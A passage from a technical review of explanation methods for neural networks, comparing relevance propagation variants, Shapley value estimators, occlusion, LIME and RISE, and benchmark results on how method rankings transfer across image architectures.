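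The match on ViT-B/16 is less independent than it looks, because Lee and Millan Arias tuned DynamicLRP to copy AttnLRP's settings for that model. They set γ to 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for linear layers, skipped the softmax, and sent relevance only through the last multiplication in each attention module. DynamicLRP removes the need to write code for each model, but someone still has to choose the rules and settings.

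Lee and Millan Arias also tested two language models that answer questions from a given text. The highest-scoring token was part of the model's answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. This test is rather easy to pass, since a method could score well by marking the answer without finding the words that led the model to it. The experiments included no simpler method for comparison. For the other 11 models, including Mamba and the speech models, they measured only coverage.

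Working with operations also creates a problem that working with modules avoids. A programmer can write a normalization as one built-in operation or as a chain of squares, sums and divisions. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length again gives 0.6 as the first entry of the output. Holding the denominator fixed gives the inputs scores of 0.6 and 0 for that entry. A program that treats the division only as a product of two input-dependent factors might instead give each factor half of the 0.6. The denominator's half would then be split between the inputs in proportion to their squares, 9 and 16, making the scores 0.408 and 0.192. Both pairs add up to 0.6, but the second gives about a third of the credit to an input that lowers the output.

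### HiLRP: four types of operation

In September 2026, Nishankar and colleagues released HiLRP for a narrower set of models, vision transformers that compute attention in unusual ways or shrink their token grid partway through. They argue that these models differ mainly in how they arrange operations, and they sort the operations into four types.

| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections, pooling | Divide in proportion to contributions |
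| Product of two input-dependent factors | Query times key, attention weights times values | Hold one factor fixed |
| Normalization or gate | Softmax, layer normalization, the denominator of linear attention | Hold the denominator or gate fixed |
| Reindexing | Cutting the grid into windows, shifting it, joining vectors | Return each score to where its value came from |

The proof of conservation covers each type of operation first, then sequences of them. For a linear map, the shares of an output's score that go to its inputs add up to one, so summing over all the outputs gives back the original total. Holding a factor fixed turns the second and third types into linear maps, and reindexing only moves scores around. Because every step preserves the total, any sequence of steps does too, so a new architecture built from these four types needs no new proof.

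Swin's patch-merging layer, for example, joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one long vector, normalizes it and multiplies it by a weight matrix. Going backward, HiLRP divides the relevance among the vector's entries in proportion to their contributions, passes it through the normalization with the denominator fixed, and returns each entry's score to the patch it came from.

A user still has to assign each module to a type, whereas DynamicLRP recognizes operations automatically. It is easy to assign a module incorrectly. For example, a popular library of vision models defines some normalization layers in a way that bypasses a rule attached to the general class. Such a layer sets the relevance of every token to zero without raising an error, so HiLRP checks every normalization and stops if one runs without its rule.

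#### A failure that localization tests miss

The benchmark covers HiLRP and 14 other methods across ten architectures, but it has HiLRP scores only for the eight transformers. On five of these, Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with a naive extension of AttnLRP that uses plain gradients wherever AttnLRP has no rule. The table gives Pointing Game results and the sum of each map's scores divided by the output, a ratio that should be 1.

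| Model | Naive AttnLRP, pointing | Naive AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, pointing | HiLRP, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

With naive AttnLRP, total relevance collapsed to zero on four models and tripled on the fifth, yet the maps looked fine. On EfficientViT-B2, the peak was on the object in 93% of images, and on Swin the inflated map did slightly better than HiLRP. A map whose large positive and negative scores cancel to zero still has a peak, and tripling every score in a map doesn't move its peak. A user who looked at the heatmaps or ran the usual localization test would see no sign that the scores were no longer meaningful.

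This is the most useful finding in the paper, since the check takes almost no work. Anyone who runs LRP on a new model can add up the scores and compare the sum with the output.

HiLRP only partly passes the same check, since its scores add up to between 13% and 77% of the output. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim exact conservation only for tokens, not pixels. They attribute the loss to the gamma rule in the layers that first turn pixels into tokens. This explanation seems incomplete, because the gamma rule in their own formula preserves the total apart from biases and the stabilizer. On EfficientViT-B2, the total also depends heavily on γ, a setting that the theory does not determine.

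In the comparison described earlier, HiLRP's rank correlation with Shapley values was 0.53 on both a small Swin model and PVT-v2, and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. It beat the gradient methods on all three. Grad-CAM was statistically indistinguishable from it on Swin and PVT-v2, but not on EfficientViT-B2. The comparison leaves out naive AttnLRP, so we can't tell whether the collapse of the total affects the ranking of the scores or only their meaning.

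#### What the four types leave out

MobileViT-v2 contains a normalization that subtracts an average over the whole image, so every position depends on every other. Nishankar and colleagues tried holding that average fixed, but this made localization worse without improving conservation, so they dropped the idea and left the model out of their conservation results. In their table, HiLRP scored lowest on the plain ViT-B/16, the simplest transformer in the set, with 0.70 against 0.78 for naive AttnLRP and 0.93 for Grad-CAM. They nevertheless describe MobileViT-v2, where HiLRP scored 0.86, as its weakest case.

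State-space models need a fifth rule for the selective scan, the recurrence whose coefficients change with the input. MambaLRP's repair is an obvious candidate because it treats those coefficients as fixed, which makes the scan linear. It would still need testing on the vision models that HiLRP is meant for.

### Does conservation make an explanation faithful?

Conserving relevance is not enough, because a method that gave the whole output score to the top-left pixel of every image would also conserve it. Achtibat and colleagues accept this and add that the way relevance is divided among a layer's inputs should also follow the function that the layer computes.

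*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that different sets of scores can satisfy conservation. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24, and apply AttnLRP's rule, which gives each factor in a product half of the product's relevance. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the first split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the pair, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are (12, 6, 6). Both sets add up to 24, but they differ even though the two networks compute the same function, so the rule lacks implementation invariance. Leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in the output when one input is removed, are 24 for every input in both networks.

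The same thing happens in a trained model. Without a softmax, attention is a product of three matrices, and software can multiply either pair first. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and ran them on images of handwritten digits. The AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Engineers make this choice in practice, since linear attention exists largely because one order takes less computation than the other.

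They then compared LRP with leave-one-out scores on BERT, using two sets of film reviews. The deletion score in the table comes from a separate test that removes words in order of relevance, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Short reviews, correlation | Short reviews, deletion score | Long reviews, correlation | Long reviews, deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
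| CP-LRP (attention fixed) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On short reviews, skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, mostly in the middle and later layers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers similar evidence from a vision transformer, where sending ordinary gradients through the attention block lowered a localization score from 0.711 to 0.624. The evidence against the softmax rule is suggestive but not conclusive, because on long reviews the two LRP versions had nearly the same agreement, and in the verb test AttnLRP did better than fixed attention on BERT.

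Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", removing either word alone may not change the prediction, so both get a score near zero even though together they determine it. This seems to happen in practice, since on long reviews leave-one-out's ranking scored less than half as well on the deletion test as either version of LRP (last row of the table). A low correlation with leave-one-out scores is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, at least for long texts.

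A test inside the model provides better evidence for LRP. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a slightly different prompt and measured the change in the output. It then predicted these changes from a single backward pass. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the predictions had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured changes when they used ordinary gradients and 0.956 when they used LRP's rules. The LRP predictions multiply its coefficients by the change in activation, not by the activation itself, so they need not add up to the output. The benefit seems to come from the steadier backward pass that the rules produce, and conservation may be more useful as a way of finding good rules than as a goal.

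You et al. suggest giving a whole attention block one rule, so that the order of multiplication inside it no longer matters. DynamicLRP takes the opposite approach, getting its coverage from smaller units. Larger units would make the scores depend less on how the code is written, but every new kind of block would again need its own rule.

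## Shapley values, occlusion, LIME and RISE: the cost of using outputs alone

Output-only methods need none of the rules that layer-wise relevance propagation depends on, so they work unaltered on a convolutional network, a Mamba model or a tree ensemble. Their main drawback is that they need more model runs. Shapley values illustrate the difference well because researchers have found both output-only and white-box ways to compute them.

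### One definition, eight subsets

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain classifiers in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it widely known under the name SHAP. The players are the input features, and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the features in the set S. With n features, the score of feature i is

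φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This equals the average change in the output when feature i joins, over all the orders in which the features could join one at a time.

Suppose a car insurer's model gives a driver 4 risk points for being young, 2 for living in a city, and a further 6 for being young and owning a sports car. For a young city driver with a sports car, the eight subsets of these three features give these outputs.

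| Known features | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Young | 4 |
| City | 2 |
| Sports car | 0 |
| Young, city | 6 |
| Young, sports car | 10 |
| City, sports car | 2 |
| All three | 12 |

The sports car adds 0 to the empty set, 6 to "young", 0 to "city" and 6 to "young, city". The formula weights these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the sports car's score is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The same calculation gives 7 for being young and 2 for the city address. The three scores add up to 12, and the 6 points that appear only when youth and a sports car are both present are split equally between those two features.

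Lundberg and Lee showed that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only feature scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output (a form of conservation), a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset. They present this as a strong reason to prefer Shapley values to LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. It is a good reason, but the theorem leaves the choice of v open.

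Most models cannot run on a partial input, so the unknown features need some value. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to supply one in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Baseline SHAP takes the missing values from one fixed reference input. Interventional SHAP draws them from a data set, independently of the known features, and averages the outputs. Conditional SHAP, the original definition, averages the outputs over inputs that match the known features.

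Interventional and conditional SHAP can give very different scores. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where the two are always equal and average zero. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, interventional SHAP gives scores of (1, 0). Conditional SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5), because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Interventional SHAP avoids this, but it has to run the model on combinations that never occur in the data.

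### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP

KernelSHAP works on any model. It chooses some subsets, computes v for each, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature. A subset of k features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The empty and full sets would get infinite weight, so the fit has to match them exactly. With 10 features, a subset of one has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee proved that with all the subsets and these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values. With a sample of subsets they are estimates. If v averages over 100 rows of background data, each subset takes 100 model runs, so a sample of 2,000 subsets takes 200,000.

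TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, uses the structure of the trees. When a tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the input's branch. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. Doing this separately for every subset of the n features takes time of order TL2ⁿ, for T trees with up to L leaves each. (*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives TLn2ⁿ, for the scores of all n features.) TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree once, tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf, which reduces the time to order TLD², where D is the maximum depth.

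With 30 features there are 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. For 100 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, TLD² is 100 × 32 × 25 = 80,000, while TL2ⁿ is about 3.4 trillion. These expressions describe how the computation grows, not how many seconds it takes. In practice, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

DeepSHAP does something similar for neural networks, but only approximately. It finds the Shapley values of each small component and multiplies them backward through the network, much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 2 at (2, 1) and 0 at a baseline of (0, 0). Between these points the input to the ReLU rises by 3 and the output rises by 2, so DeepSHAP credits each feature with two thirds of its change, which gives (1.33, 0.67). The exact Shapley values also add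 up to 2, but they are (1.5, 0.5), because x₁ alone raises the output to 1 and x₂ alone does nothing.

| Method | Models | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any | Estimate | One run per sampled subset and background row |
| TreeSHAP | Trees and sums of trees | Exact, for its own definition of v | Order TLD² |
| DeepSHAP | Networks with a rule for every component | Approximation | Roughly one forward and one backward pass per baseline |

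Lundberg and Lee list easy solutions for linear layers, max-pooling and activation functions with a single input. Their list does not include attention or layer normalization, so DeepSHAP has the same portability problem as layer-wise relevance propagation.

### When exact values are tractable

TreeSHAP does not compute exact Shapley values for the conditional average, although its inventors describe v as that average. At each split, it weights the branches by all the training rows that reached the split, including rows that disagree with known features elsewhere in the tree. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) points out this discrepancy and proves that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no correction can remove it in polynomial time, because computing conditional SHAP over a data set is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting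 the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check).

Their main result is that when features are independent, so that the conditional and interventional versions coincide, computing SHAP is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average, so the average can be computed from the scores. To compute the scores from averages when features are yes-or-no, they replace each feature's probability p with (p + z)/(1 + z). Multiplying the average output by (1 + z)ⁿ then gives a polynomial in z, in which the coefficient of zᵏ is the total of v over subsets of size k. Computing the average for n + 1 values of z gives enough equations to solve for all the coefficients, and the Shapley values follow from these.

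The difficulty of computing SHAP values can depend more on the choice of output than on the choice of model. The average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but not for logistic regression. Logistic regression's SHAP values are therefore #P-hard to compute, even though the model only passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid. If a user explains the weighted sum instead of the probability, each feature's score is simply its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

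Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues found a similar split among tree ensembles, and mapped out how it varies with the definition of v.

| Model | Baseline and interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up their trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time for independent features, hard over a data set |
| Tree ensembles that output a class by vote | Hard | Hard |
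| Sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks | Hard | Hard |

Even baseline SHAP, the simplest version, is hard to compute for the neural networks. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) reports that for models that add up one function per feature, the difficulty of computing SHAP also depends on whether the task is regression or classification. This is not true of any other explanation type the paper covers.

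Restricting the network can make exact SHAP tractable. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, exact SHAP takes polynomial time if the width is fixed, but stays hard if only the depth is fixed. Computing a different kind of Shapley value can also help. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders that respect a causal graph, with causes joining before effects. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) proves that for decision trees they take polynomial time to compute on data that follows a Naive Bayes model, where ordinary conditional SHAP is intractable.

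Hardness results describe the worst case, and Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, computed exact Shapley values for some ordinary networks. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, starts with all subsets of features in one group and computes lower and upper bounds on the output for the whole group. If the bounds are too far apart, it picks a feature and splits the group into subsets with and without that feature. When the output is the same across a large group, the algorithm doesn't have to evaluate each subset separately.

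On tables of data, the standard program that enumerates every subset was faster than VeriSHAP up to about 2²⁰ subsets, then ran out of memory. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ subsets, which took about five minutes at the largest size. For one data set with 2⁶⁰ subsets, it bounded the values to within 10% of the output in 13 seconds. It also explained a small digit classifier over 64 image regions exactly in 34 seconds. However, it failed to find tight bounds on three data sets with fewer than 60 features, so its success depends on more than the number of features.

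VeriSHAP is a white-box method. It passes intervals through the layers, as Thrun's Validity Interval Analysis did in the 1990s, so it needs a way to bound each operation. On one data set, computing exact Shapley values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network, 70 seconds with Swish and 670 seconds with tanh. All three networks were small and fully connected, unlike language models.

### Why a gradient is so much cheaper

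A neural network layer that multiplies its input by an m × n matrix does mn multiplications. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the matrix's transpose, which takes another mn. Where two activations multiply each other, as in attention, the backward pass needs two products instead of one. The whole backward pass therefore takes a small constant multiple of the forward pass's computation, and it yields the derivative with respect to every input feature at once.

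Someone who sees only a model's outputs has to estimate the gradient by changing one input feature slightly, running the model again and comparing the outputs, then repeating this for every feature. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so this takes 150,529 runs, including one on the original image. With white-box access, the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, this is about 1/50,000 of the compute, but it needs more memory because the software has to keep the activations from the forward pass.

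The gap applies to gradients, which people using only a model's outputs rarely want. Hiding part of an image is a different test from slightly changing a pixel, and it can detect an effect where the gradient is zero. In practice, output-only methods reduce the number of runs by working with patches or larger regions instead of pixels.

### Occlusion, LIME and RISE

**Occlusion** slides a grey or black square over the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. For a 224-pixel image and a 16-pixel square, this takes 197 model runs if the square moves 16 pixels at a time, including one run on the original image. The total rises to 730 runs with 8-pixel steps and 43,682 with one-pixel steps.

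**LIME** divides the image into regions of similar pixels, switches off random sets of regions, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Samples closer to the original image get more weight. Each sample requires one run of the model being explained, and the user chooses the number of samples. An ordinary linear fit needs more samples than regions, and users usually take many more. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for digit images, with each pixel as its own region.

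**RISE** masks the image at random thousands of times and runs the model on each masked version. A pixel's score is, in effect, the average output over the masked images that leave it visible.

The insurance example shows how these differ. Here LIME and RISE use all eight subsets with equal weight.

| Feature | Shapley value | Occlusion | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
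| City | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Sports car | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Occlusion's scores add up to 18 instead of 12, because removing either youth or the sports car loses the same 6 points. Its scores can also be too low. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing just one changes nothing, so both get zero.

LIME matches the Shapley values here because no effect depends on all three features together. If the weights favoured nearly complete inputs so strongly that only the original and the three inputs with one feature removed counted, LIME would give 10, 2 and 6, the same as occlusion. The choice of weights can therefore change the result, and Lundberg and Lee criticize the rule of thumb used to set LIME's weights.

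RISE gives every feature a high score. A fourth feature with no effect would get 4.5, the average output over all the subsets. In the 2026 image benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues scored how concentrated each method's maps were, with higher scores for more concentrated maps. RISE scored below 0.04 on all eight models, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.34 and 0.75. RISE also had the best average rank for stability under small changes to the image. Some of that stability probably comes from its nearly flat maps, as with Attention Rollout.

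### What the timings show

The benchmark also timed each method, averaging over 1,000 images and eight models. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) reports older timings, averaged over 100 explanations of ResNet50. All times are in milliseconds per explanation.

| Method | Nishankar and colleagues | Novello and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 | 63 |
| Gradient times input | 22.1 | 23 |
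| Grad-CAM | 26.5 | – |
| Plain gradient | 31.9 | 360 |
| Integrated Gradients | 480 | 1,024 |
| RISE | 670 | 8,427 |
| LIME | 1,488 | 6,480 |
| KernelSHAP | – | 4,097 |
| Occlusion | 11,011 | – |

These figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. SmoothGrad averages several gradients, so it can't take less work than computing one, yet it is listed as faster than the plain gradient in both columns. Gradient times input is also listed as faster, although it adds a multiplication to the plain gradient. Start-up time and software differences probably explain this.

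The large gaps in running time are more believable. In the benchmark, RISE took about 25 times as long as Grad-CAM, LIME 56 times and occlusion 415 times. The order of these three depends on the settings, since RISE was faster than LIME in one comparison and slower in the other. Running time depends on the number of passes through the model. Integrated Gradients is a white-box method, but its running time is closer to that of RISE than to that of Grad-CAM because it needs a forward and a backward pass at every point on its line. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the slower methods offer little benefit for the extra time, a judgement based largely on how well the maps locate objects.

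### A long prompt behind an API

Eleven seconds is tolerable for one image. Language models make the arithmetic worse, because inputs are long and customers pay for every token.

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the user wants to know which ones led to the answer. Someone with the model's weights can compute the gradient for all 2,000 embeddings in one forward and one backward pass. A customer with only API access who removes one token at a time needs 2,001 runs, which use about 4 million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, this costs $8, compared with 0.4 cents for a single run. KernelSHAP with five subsets per token takes 10,000 runs, and exact Shapley values would require evaluating 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

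Grouping the input greatly reduces the number of runs. Removing one paragraph at a time from a 50-paragraph prompt takes 51 runs, though the explanation can't identify individual sentences. Some of that reduction is lost if the interface returns text without probabilities, because the customer has to run each version many times and count how often the answer stays the same. Running each version 100 times brings the total to 5,100 runs and gives a standard error of 5 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

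### Sampling noise

Methods that sample subsets give a slightly different answer each time. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of model runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times and found that KernelSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer model runs than the older approach of sampling feature orders.

A single estimate gives no indication of its error. To measure the spread, Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times on a mushroom data set, using the largest sample that fitted in memory. The 100 runs took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP computed the exact answer in 25 seconds. One KernelSHAP run is much quicker than VeriSHAP, so the estimate is still the sensible choice when rough scores are enough.

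### Masked inputs mislead some models more than others

More runs reduce sampling noise, but they don't make the altered inputs any more like the training data. When black squares cover parts of a dog photograph, the model can respond to the squares as well as to the dog. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting errors "missingness bias".

Jain and colleagues removed 16 × 16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs and compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, ViT-S. For ResNet-50, they blacked out the patches. Its predictions drifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and had little to do with the original by the time a quarter of the image was gone. Its prediction often changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first. For ViT-S, they deleted the patches' tokens, so the model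 processed only the remaining ones. Its prediction mostly stayed the same, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

The bias carries over into explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight mask colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. On ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones did. When they removed the top-ranked patches to see whether the prediction changed, LIME's ranking did no better than a random ranking on ResNet-50, but clearly better on ViT-S. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out solved the problem, but the explanation then describes the retrained network.

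This is strong evidence that LIME's quality depends on the architecture, even though LIME uses only the model's outputs. However, the main comparison changes both the model and the way of removing patches. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out patches for a vision transformer that detects brain tumours, and its predictions shifted toward "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. Using a transformer is evidently not enough to prevent this shift, and much of the benefit must come from deleting tokens.

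*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends deleting tokens for the same reason, and gives further examples of masked images that ResNet-50 gets wrong. But deleting tokens means changing the forward pass, so LIME with this repair is no longer an output-only method, and a customer who can only reach the model through an API cannot use it. Token deletion also suits only some transformers. A plain vision transformer accepts any set of tokens, but Swin arranges them in windows and merges neighbours, and hybrids with convolutional layers need a complete grid.

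Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. It replaces the class scores z with Wz + b, fitting W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on the originals. With m classes, there are only m² + m parameters to fit, and any local optimum is also global. Fitting a separate correction for each level of masking worked better than using one for all levels. On brain scans, they found that the correction made LIME and SHAP rankings more faithful by their measure. They also tested it on a language model and on tree ensembles.

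MCal has two weaknesses. It needs class scores, which a text-only interface does not return, and it trains the corrected model to repeat its original answer even when the mask hides the tumour rather than the background. The correction does not take the mask as input, so it cannot selectively restore the right answer, but it may still conceal some real loss of evidence. When a user explains a class score instead of a probability, b has no effect on Shapley values, because adding a constant to every output leaves the differences between outputs unchanged.

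Dishonest developers can also exploit unnatural inputs. Sridhar and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can build a model that uses race or gender on real inputs without methods such as LIME and SHAP revealing it. The model only has to detect masked inputs and behave differently on them.

### No view of the computation

Exact Shapley values with a fixed value function v depend only on the function a model computes, so they are implementation-invariant. This is an advantage over layer-wise relevance propagation, whose scores can change when a programmer multiplies the same matrices in a different order.

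Using outputs alone also limits what these methods can reveal. Two models that give the same outputs get the same scores, even if one retrieves a stored answer and the other computes it. The methods can show that a word in the prompt mattered, but not which layer used it or what the model combined it with. Someone who wants to find a component and alter it needs the activations.

### Fewer runs, or one trained explainer

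Novello and colleagues use better statistics to reduce the number of times the model must be run. Their method divides an image into a 7 × 7 grid and shows or hides each of the 49 patches at random. It scores each patch by how much the whole distribution of outputs differs between when the patch is visible and when it is hidden, using a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. An earlier method based on variance (Sobol indices) needs about 51 times as many runs for an error of the same order, because it must draw extra samples for each patch.

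They used either 764 or 1,536 runs. With 764, the method took 0.96 seconds on ResNet50, compared with 8.4 for RISE. When they removed the top-ranked patches first, the class score fell slightly faster than with RISE (0.106 against 0.114, where lower is better). When they added patches to a blank image, RISE did better (0.554 against 0.470, where higher is better). On an object detector, the method took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for a version of RISE and 192 for KernelSHAP.

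The method can also score pairs of patches, which occlusion misses. In a photograph of a puma, the two sides of its whiskers mattered more as a pair than any single patch did. But the scores have no sign, so a patch that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

Novello and colleagues say that this closes the speed gap with white-box methods. That is true for Integrated Gradients, which took 1.02 seconds, but the method still takes about seven times as long as Grad-CAM++, which took 0.13 seconds. It also needs 764 runs, which is still a lot for anyone who pays by the run.

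The other reply is to do most of the computation in advance. FastSHAP, one of the estimators that Boetius and colleagues list, trains a second neural network to predict Shapley values directly from the input. Explaining a new input then takes a single pass through that network and no runs of the original model. Training takes a great many runs, so the approach makes sense only when many inputs must be explained. If training used 10 million runs and KernelSHAP needed 2,000 per input, FastSHAP would use fewer runs in total after 5,000 inputs.

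The saving makes the method less portable. The training procedure needs only outputs and works for any model, but the finished explainer has learned the behaviour of one model and may not be useful for another. Replacing the model may mean training the explainer again, which loses the convenience that Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted from general methods.

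## Do results carry over from one image model to another?

Researchers developed most image explanation methods on convolutional networks. Anyone who uses those early tests to choose a method for a transformer assumes that the same methods will do well on both architectures. Nishankar and colleagues tested this assumption in their August 2026 benchmark, whose results for Grad-CAM and Rollout appeared earlier.

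The researchers ran 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained image models, or backbones, using 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that marks each object's exact outline. They used every method to explain the class the model predicted. They then took the absolute value of each score and rescaled every heatmap to the range 0 to 1.

| Methods | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | The other six transformers |
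|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, GradientSHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion, RISE, LIME | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention Rollout | No | Yes | No |
| AttnLRP | No | Yes | No |

GradientSHAP is related to Integrated Gradients and averages over randomly chosen baselines. AttnLRP's software had no rules for the other six transformers, so the comparisons between backbones cover 11 methods. HiLRP has since provided those rules.

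The benchmark has five main measures of quality:

- Faithfulness Correlation hides random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with higher scores cause larger falls in the output.
- Faithfulness Estimate makes a similar comparison but hides pixels in order of their scores, 448 at a time.
- The Pointing Game checks whether the heatmap's highest point lies inside a box around the object.
- Max-Sensitivity records how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.
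- Sparseness measures how concentrated the heatmap is.

Nishankar and colleagues also timed the methods and scored six of them against the objects' exact outlines (the dense-mask score).

### The rankings agree only weakly

To see whether rankings transfer, they ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each backbone and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of backbones. A correlation of 1 means that two backbones put the methods in the same order, and 0 is the correlation expected by chance. The average was 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

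That average covers only one measure. For the other measures, the average can be derived from the published results of Friedman tests, which check whether some methods consistently rank above others.

| Measure | Average rank correlation between backbones | p-value of the Friedman test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.74 | < 0.0001 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.38 | < 0.0001 |
| Pointing Game | 0.35 | 0.0002 |
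| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | −0.02 | 0.57 |

Sparseness results carry over best between models, but sparseness is the least informative measure of quality. LIME scores whole regions and the plain gradient scores single pixels, so their heatmaps differ in sparseness whichever model is used.

Recalculating the correlations from the published Pointing Game scores gives the same average of 0.35 and shows that nearly all the disagreement involves the two EfficientViT models, which use linear attention.

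| Pairs of backbones | Number of pairs | All 11 methods | Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses linear attention | 15 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| One uses linear attention | 12 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Both use linear attention | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All pairs | 28 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Rankings of explanation methods on ResNet-50 are a reasonable guide to their rankings on the other transformers but no guide to those on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. Most of the mismatch comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which do well on ResNet-50 but badly on linear attention. Without them, the correlation between the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rankings rises from 0.17 to 0.87. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings do not transfer reliably across architectures. Their scores support a narrower conclusion, that class activation maps transfer badly to linear attention while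 the other methods keep much of their order.

### What the measures can bear

The Pointing Game is too easy. The boxes cover 59% of the average image, so a random point scores about 0.6, and on ResNet-50 eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92. On MobileViT-v2, nine methods scored between 0.88 and 0.92, so their ranking there means little.

A random map gets only 0.18 on the dense-mask score, so methods have more room to improve on chance. No method exceeded 0.60 on any backbone, so at least 40% of the heatmap's total value always fell outside the object. VarGrad tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones, although Grad-CAM had looked stronger in the Pointing Game. Nishankar and colleagues prefer the dense-mask score, but it still measures localization rather than faithfulness.

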